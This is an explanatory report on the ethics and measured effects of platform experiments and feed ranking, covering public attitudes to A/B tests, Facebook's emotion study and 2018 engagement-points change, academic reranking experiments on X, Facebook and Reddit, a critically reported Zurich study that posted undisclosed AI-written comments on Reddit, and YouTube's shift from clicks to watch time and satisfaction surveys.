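Meyer, Heck and colleagues then investigated whether people really think this way, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Each participant rated a decision to adopt policy A, adopt policy B, or run a randomised test of the two. The first study described a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting them on posters, but only 2.74 to a test comparing the two. Health professionals reacted in much the same way. Across the four experiments in which the researchers coded people's comments, 18 percent of those who rated a test complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than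 1 percent of those who rated a policy.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion after six studies of corporate policies. People accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of a company that wants its staff to go to the gym. People don't mind a test of a €5 reward, but they object to a test of a fine because they object to the fine.

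In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explained how the earlier result could have arisen without any dislike of experiments. Suppose a restaurant has two desserts, one containing milk and the other peanuts. If 30 percent of customers can't have milk and a different 30 percent can't have peanuts, 30 percent will object to each dessert, but 60 percent will object to being given one at random. A fair comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the test and their rating of the policy they like less. Participants in the earlier studies had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using new data from 99 participants to estimate how strongly one person's two ratings would correlate. Across the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the test and 3.44 for the less-liked policy,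 so the apparent aversion disappeared.

The original percentages fit this explanation. In the teacher wellbeing scenario, 12.1 percent objected to one policy, 27.8 percent to the other and 31.7 percent to the test, well below the 39.9 percent who might have objected to the test if no one disliked both policies. Objections to the test exceeded the sum of objections to the policies in only one of the seven scenarios, by 0.3 percentage points. The hospital and drug scenarios showed larger effects, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought the wording of those scenarios was unfair to the test. For example, only participants who read about the hospital test learned that the director had two safety measures available and was giving each patient just one.

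In response, Meyer's group improved the design by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them, so that everyone knew all the options (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*).

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the test | Objected to the test but to neither policy | Ranked the test best |
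|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% |
| Blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% |

The test scored below the less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, which meets the critics' standard for aversion. This is good evidence that some people dislike the test itself. But they were a minority, and in the walk-in clinic scenario most participants ranked the test first.

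Disapproval in a survey may also not predict what people would do. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked people in Germany about a scheme to help poor households replace old refrigerators. While 39 percent thought an experiment was the most morally appropriate option, 61 percent said they would choose one. When participants' votes could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent voted for the experiment, as did 67 percent of a group of policymakers and practitioners. Participants had a reason to want the information, because they could later earn money by predicting the results. They were also voting on a public programme, and might be less willing to approve an experiment by a company testing ways to keep people scrolling.

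None of Heck and colleagues' scenarios involved a social media feed, so the corporate studies are probably a closer guide to Facebook's case. Simonsohn thinks users objected to Facebook prioritizing sad posts, and would have objected even more if it had done so for everyone. That may be true, but users could have objected only if they knew about the change. Companies rarely announce changes to their ranking systems, and users can't easily detect that their feed has become slightly sadder.

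### The cost of publishing

If people object mainly to the policy being tested, somebody should review the changes companies launch. If they object to the test itself, they will tend to criticize companies that measure the effects of their changes and ignore those that launch changes without measuring them. In either case, strictly reviewing only published research gives companies a reason to stop publishing. Facebook got into trouble for its experiment because it published the results in a journal. It could have run the same test, kept the results private and changed the feed for everyone without any outside board taking an interest.

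At the time, Relias Media's *Special Report* quoted the bioethicist Eric Meslin as warning that attacking Facebook could "drive research underground". Meyer and colleagues also warned that policymakers who expect objections may skip testing or do it in secret. Simonsohn says that several companies stopped working with academics on experiments after the outcry. Facebook kept doing research but left later studies of users' wellbeing unpublished, including some on teenagers.

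This is a reason to review launches as well as published research. But a full committee could not consider every test. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues, who have long experience of testing at large companies. That is about 400 every working day, and most have effects of less than one percent. In a workable system, somebody would have to pick out the few changes that could seriously affect people.

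### Facebook's own review process

In October 2014, Schroepfer announced clearer guidelines, training for engineers and a panel of senior staff. Research would need enhanced review if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or a deeply personal subject, such as emotions, or if it involved work with academics.

Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, described how the system worked two years later. An employee first proposed a study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve standard product tests, such as changing a button's colour, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five specialists in research, ethics, law and policy. Work could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits to Facebook, its users and society were clear and that the possible harms had been dealt with. Jackman and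 her colleague Lauri Kanerva gave a longer account in a law journal article, *Evolving the IRB*. All five members of the group were Facebook employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*.

This was a real improvement on 2012, and a new version of the emotion experiment would have gone to the five reviewers. But they all worked for Facebook and didn't have to consult outsiders, so the group lacked the independence that the Common Rule requires of an IRB. Jackman didn't say that users had to consent, or that Facebook would publish the group's decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell how often it rejected a study.

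The process also sorted proposals by subject, so a study of sadness would get extra scrutiny. But a new ranking formula meant to increase comments could pass as an ordinary product improvement, even if it made many more people sad. The group reviewed research before it began, but managers still decided after a test whether to launch the winning version.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Review by an outside committee doesn't guarantee a better result. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than a thousand comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers didn't disclose that AI wrote the comments, some of which were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, they used another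 AI model to guess a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from past posts and tailor the comment to that person. In draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

Unlike Facebook's test, this project was reviewed by a university ethics committee before it began. The committee told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, though the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

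The Zurich experiment was smaller than Facebook's but harder to defend. Facebook had withheld some real posts, while the Zurich researchers lied to people who had come for an honest argument by posting under false identities. Meyer's defence doesn't help here, because hardly anyone would accept a forum where all the comments came from machines describing invented traumas.

The university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning when the moderators went public in April 2025. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The university also promised stricter review. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* that ethical review can become box-ticking, and that boards may be ill-equipped to judge the risks of such studies. They added that companies' own A/B tests often get even less oversight.

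### Changes to the rules since 2014

The United States revised the Common Rule in 2018 but still left out most privately funded research. In 2019, two senators proposed the DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to get users' informed consent for behavioural experiments and to have an independent board review them. Congress did not pass it.

Since 2002, a broader Maryland law has required research on human subjects to follow the federal rules no matter who pays for it. Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that this law applied to Facebook. But a company can still argue that a private product test isn't research as the Common Rule defines it, though this is much harder to argue about a test it has published in a scientific journal.

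The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature's risks before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the risks the law covers, whether or not anyone calls the launch an experiment. The platforms carry out these assessments themselves.

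## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and experiments on engagement-based ranking

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's news feed. Until then the feed had been meant to show each user relevant posts, but now it was supposed to get friends and relatives talking to each other more. The company called its optimisation target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than talking to each other.

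Facebook's researchers came to believe that the new ranking was making the site angrier. The public learned this in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a report based on leaked internal documents.

### Why Facebook changed the feed

The documents describe a commercial motive for the change, which Zuckerberg presented as a sacrifice. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff worried that users might eventually leave. The teams that investigated suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem, but they "never really figured out why metrics declined", a data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo. In an internal training video, one employee said that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users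 into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

These motives conflict when the posts that start the most conversation are not good for people, such as when an argument produces more comments than a pleasant exchange between friends.

### Scoring two posts

Facebook measured meaningful interaction with a points system. Hagey and Horwitz report these values:

| Interaction | Points |
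|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or RSVP to an event | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In January 2018, comments earned 15 to 30 points depending on their length, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that reactions earned more points than likes because Facebook took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression.

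Staff built the first version of MSI in just over a month at the end of 2017, CNN Business reported. An employee asked in an internal note how anyone could use "rigorous research and science" to choose the weights in so little time. A Facebook spokeswoman said that a lot of research had led to MSI and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Those tests could only show which versions did best on the metric Facebook had chosen.

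An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose a thousand people see a friend's holiday photos and another thousand see a post attacking a political party:

| | Holiday photos | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 150 | 30 |
| Emoji reactions (5 points) | 30 | 30 |
| Reshares without text (5 points) | 4 | 15 |
| Long comments (30 points) | 4 | 25 |
| Total interactions | 188 | 100 |
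| Total points | 150 + 150 + 20 + 120 = **440** | 30 + 150 + 75 + 750 = **1,005** |

The political post gets about half as many interactions as the photos but more than twice as many points. Comments account for three quarters of its score, and a long insult counts as much as a long message of congratulations. If a comment is worth c points, the photos score 320 + 4c and the political post scores 255 + 25c, so the political post scores higher whenever c is more than about 3.1. Over most of its range, Facebook's comment weight was at least five times that threshold.

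Facebook later cut the value of reactions to between 0 and 2 points. Even if every reaction to the photos was a heart worth 2 points and every reaction to the attack was an angry face worth nothing, the attack would still score higher, 855 to 350. The multipliers could have had a larger effect. If only friends responded to the photos and only strangers responded to the attack, discounting strangers' interactions by 60 percent would put the photos first. But friends also argue about politics, and the discount doesn't apply to their interactions.

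Evidence suggests that attacks on political opponents spread well. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and daily user numbers had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful.

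When data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

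Political parties made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

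Publishers and politicians have reasons to blame Facebook for what they post. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in reversing the change. Politics was also getting nastier for other reasons. One security firm counted 43 percent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, but the clashes could explain much of that increase. Still, parties in different countries described the same incentive, the one the points system would be expected to create. The most direct evidence comes from Facebook's test of removing part of the formula.

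### The fixes Facebook adopted and refused

In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. His colleagues later focused on a component called downstream MSI. It raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again, so a post could rank highly in one person's feed because it was likely to start arguments among other people.

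Early tests showed that weakening this component for posts about civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other kinds of posts. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he didn't think the company could "go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

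This was a strange test because Stepanov's team was arguing that some of the interactions MSI counted were harmful. Removing those interactions would tend to lower MSI, so if the team was right, a fall in the metric was partly a sign that the fix was working.

Facebook went further in some countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an undated internal document, Facebook staff planned to remove the downstream component for all content in "at-risk" countries, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. They intended to measure the effects on misinformation, inflammatory content, and "core growth metrics" such as MSI and the number of visits.

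Facebook eventually stopped counting angry reactions altogether, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics outweighed the benefits. Stepanov's team had made a similar point more than a year earlier.

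### Haugen's disclosures and the company's reply

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who copied them before she left the company and gave them to the Journal and to US authorities. She identified herself publicly in October 2021. Gizmodo later published a selection of the documents on ranking. Before the documents became public, outsiders could see that Facebook was full of arguments, but they did not know that its staff had linked these arguments to particular terms in the ranking formula, or that the chief executive had personally rejected a proposed fix.

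Facebook defended the change. According to Canal Meio, spokesman Drew Pusateri said the goal was still to prioritise posts that inspire interactions between family and friends, and that the company kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some of these divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

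Facebook's researchers had written that the ranking rewarded outrage, which could be true even if polarisation had many older causes, so Stone was answering a stronger claim than his colleagues had made. But he was right that the leaked documents didn't show how much a feed's ranking changes what its users think. Measuring this effect requires an experiment in which similar people see different feeds.

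### The 2020 election studies

The first large experiments of this kind took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics on a series of studies. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the company moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from late September to late December, while the rest kept the normal algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that the researchers recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the other party.

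People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both services, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

A companion experiment had a similar result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed noticeably. Limiting reshares didn't change people's attitudes either, though Facebook staff had singled out reshares as the main problem with MSI.

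In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) started a dispute over the chronological-feed study by pointing out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, during the experiment. Some of them pushed untrustworthy news down the feed after the election. The control group's algorithm had therefore changed partway through, and Guess and colleagues had not reported it.

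Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Without a 24 percent drop, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78, or 22 percent fewer than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the emergency measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The measures may also have reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24 percent, since a surge in false claims about the election could have hidden part of their effect.

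On these numbers, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed in ordinary times, but by a much smaller margin. The dispute affects the findings about attitudes less directly. Nobody knows what the experiment would have found with the usual algorithm, because Meta has not disclosed when most of the measures started or what each one did. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that Meta had been citing the study as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

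### What people engage with and what they say they want

Later researchers studied ranking without a platform's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

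The engagement-based tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, or by 0.75 among political tweets alone. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the tweets made them feel happier as well as angrier. But they valued the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. These results support a narrower criticism than critics often make, but they are still a problem for companies that treat engagement as proof of what people want. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

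Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Showing people what they say they want could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. However, they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement-based ranking.

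In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the gap between engagement and stated preferences. In autumn 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They asked what each person valued, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values that people cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

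Replies may be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to content that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, a system with weights like these will show them more such posts, much as the 30 points Facebook gave to comments would have done. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that this happens. Their engagement data covered only 149 people on a single day, and they call for experiments to test the idea.

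### Reranking X from the outside

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested whether a different ranking would change people's feelings for longer. A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension in summer 2024 that intercepted their X feeds, sent the posts to a language model and reordered them within about three seconds.

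The model checked for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. If a political post contained at least four of them, the extension classified it as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved polarising posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's. Each group had its own control group.

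Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Over the long run, polarisation among Americans has risen by about that much every three years. Seeing fewer of these posts also reduced the anger and sadness people reported while scrolling, and seeing more increased them, but the effects on emotion had gone by the end of the experiment. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

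Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This is encouraging for those who want platforms to make such changes voluntarily, but the study was too small to rule out a commercial cost. People who saw more polarising posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in their control group. If it were real, a difference that size would matter a great deal to a platform, and Piccardi and colleagues say a larger study might detect such a difference.

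### Switching X's algorithm on and off

While Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's actual ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They used the setting that lets people choose between X's "For you" feed and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stick to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

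Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm changed some of people's political opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

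The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 27 percent more posts by political activists, but 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it introduced them to, so their feed may not change enough to affect their views.

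If this is right, the 2020 studies could have missed a real effect, because they only switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also make them react differently to the algorithm. They found the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

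### Five alternative rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. The 9,386 participants included a control group and five groups that each received a different ranking. Two rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and a fifth added articles from reliable news outlets.

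On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own. On the researchers' main index of polarization, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, about as small as the largest effect in Facebook's emotion experiment. It could also be due to chance. The team tested ten main outcomes, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 40 percent of the time. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and the result is consistent with what Piccardi and colleagues had found.

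The effects on time spent varied by platform, with people spending 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not all platforms are making the best possible trade between profit and the public good, since X could apparently have had both calmer feeds and more viewing time. But some participants may have moved from one site to another, and total time across the three sites fell by a quarter of a minute a day.

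Users also reported slightly worse experiences on social media with the new rankings, mainly in the groups that saw more news or more posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization without a significant decline in people's experience, so the worse experience may be avoidable. None of the rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

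### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Tweets from two feeds compared | One survey | Worse feelings straight after reading the algorithm's tweets |
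| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Polarising posts moved up or down | 1 week | About 2 degrees in either direction |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The experiments that reduced dislike of the other party targeted particular kinds of posts, while a chronological feed orders all posts by time. On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and their effects on dislike of the other party could have cancelled out.

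An experiment's result also depends on which outcome it measures. Party loyalty and feelings about opponents are usually stable, while opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are easier to shift. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions but none on polarization in the same people. If they had measured only polarization, they would have reported another null result.

Platforms also differ. X has an unusual amount of political content, and its algorithm favoured one side in 2023, so effects found there may not apply to Facebook or to X under another owner. The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in results, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week and Guess and colleagues found none after three months, though a change in people's feelings after one week may fade.

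A more serious limitation of all these experiments is that they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including publishers and politicians, carries on as before. If a Polish party writes angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, both the treatment and control groups see those posts, so comparing the groups cannot detect the effect. Facebook's staff had described this harm in 2019. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or region and compare what people there wrote with what people wrote elsewhere. A smaller option is to study the feedback between ranking and behaviour in an artificial setting. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one such controlled experiment, which found that rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together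 increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

### Who needed permission

The 2020 studies needed Meta's cooperation because only Meta could change its users' feeds. That cooperation gave the researchers very large samples and accurate records of what people saw, but it also meant that the company could alter the algorithm during the experiment without the researchers reporting it. Academics register their plans in advance so that nobody can quietly change them later, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms have no equivalent obligation for their ranking systems. Their own analysis relied on data that Meta had agreed to share but, as of 2024, had not updated for two years.

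Milli, Piccardi, Gauthier, Epstein, Stray and their colleagues worked without the platforms' permission but with their participants' consent. Facebook did not need users' consent when it changed the ranking for more than two billion people in 2018. Working independently limited what the researchers could do. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants to report which feed they had used. Piccardi and colleagues couldn't search all of X for polarising posts, so they took them from other participants' feeds. European law now gives approved researchers a right to some platform data, but this doesn't let them change a feed. Browser extensions can change a feed, but only on a computer, and most people use social media on their phones.

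## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

In 2012, YouTube began favouring videos that kept people watching over those that attracted the most clicks. Like Facebook's 2018 ranking change, this replaced one count of behaviour with another. In 2017, YouTube also began using surveys that asked viewers whether they had liked what they watched. YouTube, which Google owns, earns money from adverts, so its history is a useful test of whether such a business can afford to aim at anything other than engagement.

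### From clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team's priority was video views. Engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. But people were hopping from one video to the next without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that promised it and find only fans talking in their bedrooms, yet the system counted each click as a success.

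YouTube changed how it ranked suggested videos in March 2012 and search results that October. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the viewing session, including whatever people watched afterwards. In an August 2012 post, YouTube told creators that neither shortening their videos so that more people finished them nor padding them out would help.

In the post, YouTube said that clicks had rewarded misleading or suggestive thumbnails, and that longer viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Longer viewing would also create more opportunities for revenue. People were watching 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the company saw plenty of room to grow. Gamba and colleagues note that people have explained the change both as an improvement for users and as a way to sell more advertising,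 and YouTube's post supports both explanations.

Views immediately fell by 20 percent when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, the company disclosed in 2021. Total viewing time rose, but YouTube didn't publish by how much. Because longer sessions have room for more adverts, the change shows only that YouTube would give up a metric it had been proud of, not that it would give up revenue.

### Surveys and borderline videos

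Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, realised that watch time was an incomplete measure when he saw a graduation speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but nothing in the company's data recorded how much he had liked it. He also worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings watching sports highlights and make-up tutorials.

In January 2017, YouTube added a measure of satisfaction to its recommendations. Arab News reported that it was surveying nearly 10 percent of users by the end of that year. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The system gave less weight than before to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people use for different purposes. By 2021 the surveys used a scale of one to five stars, and YouTube counted the time spent on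 a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave it four or five stars. The company admitted that "not all watchtime is equal", although it had treated longer viewing as a sign of happiness nine years earlier.

YouTube kept watch time as a target when it added satisfaction. Arab News reported in 2017 that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a Google video recommender with several competing objectives, and Mozilla has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. YouTube has never published the weights it gives its objectives, which would settle the matter, or said how the 2017 change affected viewing.

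Surveys also don't screen out false videos, as Goodrow acknowledged at the time, because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. In 2019, YouTube therefore began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge whether a sample of videos is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model trained to imitate their judgements rates every video on the site. In the United States, watch time fell by 70 percent for borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to.

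YouTube may have lost very little from this. The company says that most viewers dislike such videos and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. When it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Few people answer surveys, so a company that wants to rank videos by satisfaction has to predict most of the answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a survey on about 0.5 percent of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2 percent of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

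*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers dealt with the same problem on a large commercial platform. They trained two networks at the same time. One learned from the plentiful records of what people watched and, like X's system, represented each user and each item as a list of numbers. A second, smaller network learned to predict survey ratings from those lists, using the few cases where somebody had answered a survey. Since every user and every item has a list, it can predict a rating for any pair. If people with histories like yours gave long woodworking videos five stars and prank videos two, it will predict much the same for you, even if you have never answered a survey. The recommender's reward then combines the predicted rating with engagement. The researchers also blocked the second network from altering the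 shared lists, because its changes would have been based on very few answers.

The surveys add information that behaviour doesn't provide. Christakopoulou and colleagues looked at more than two million surveyed interactions and found that people who had completed the same fraction of an item often rated it quite differently. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and tests its model's predictions against them.

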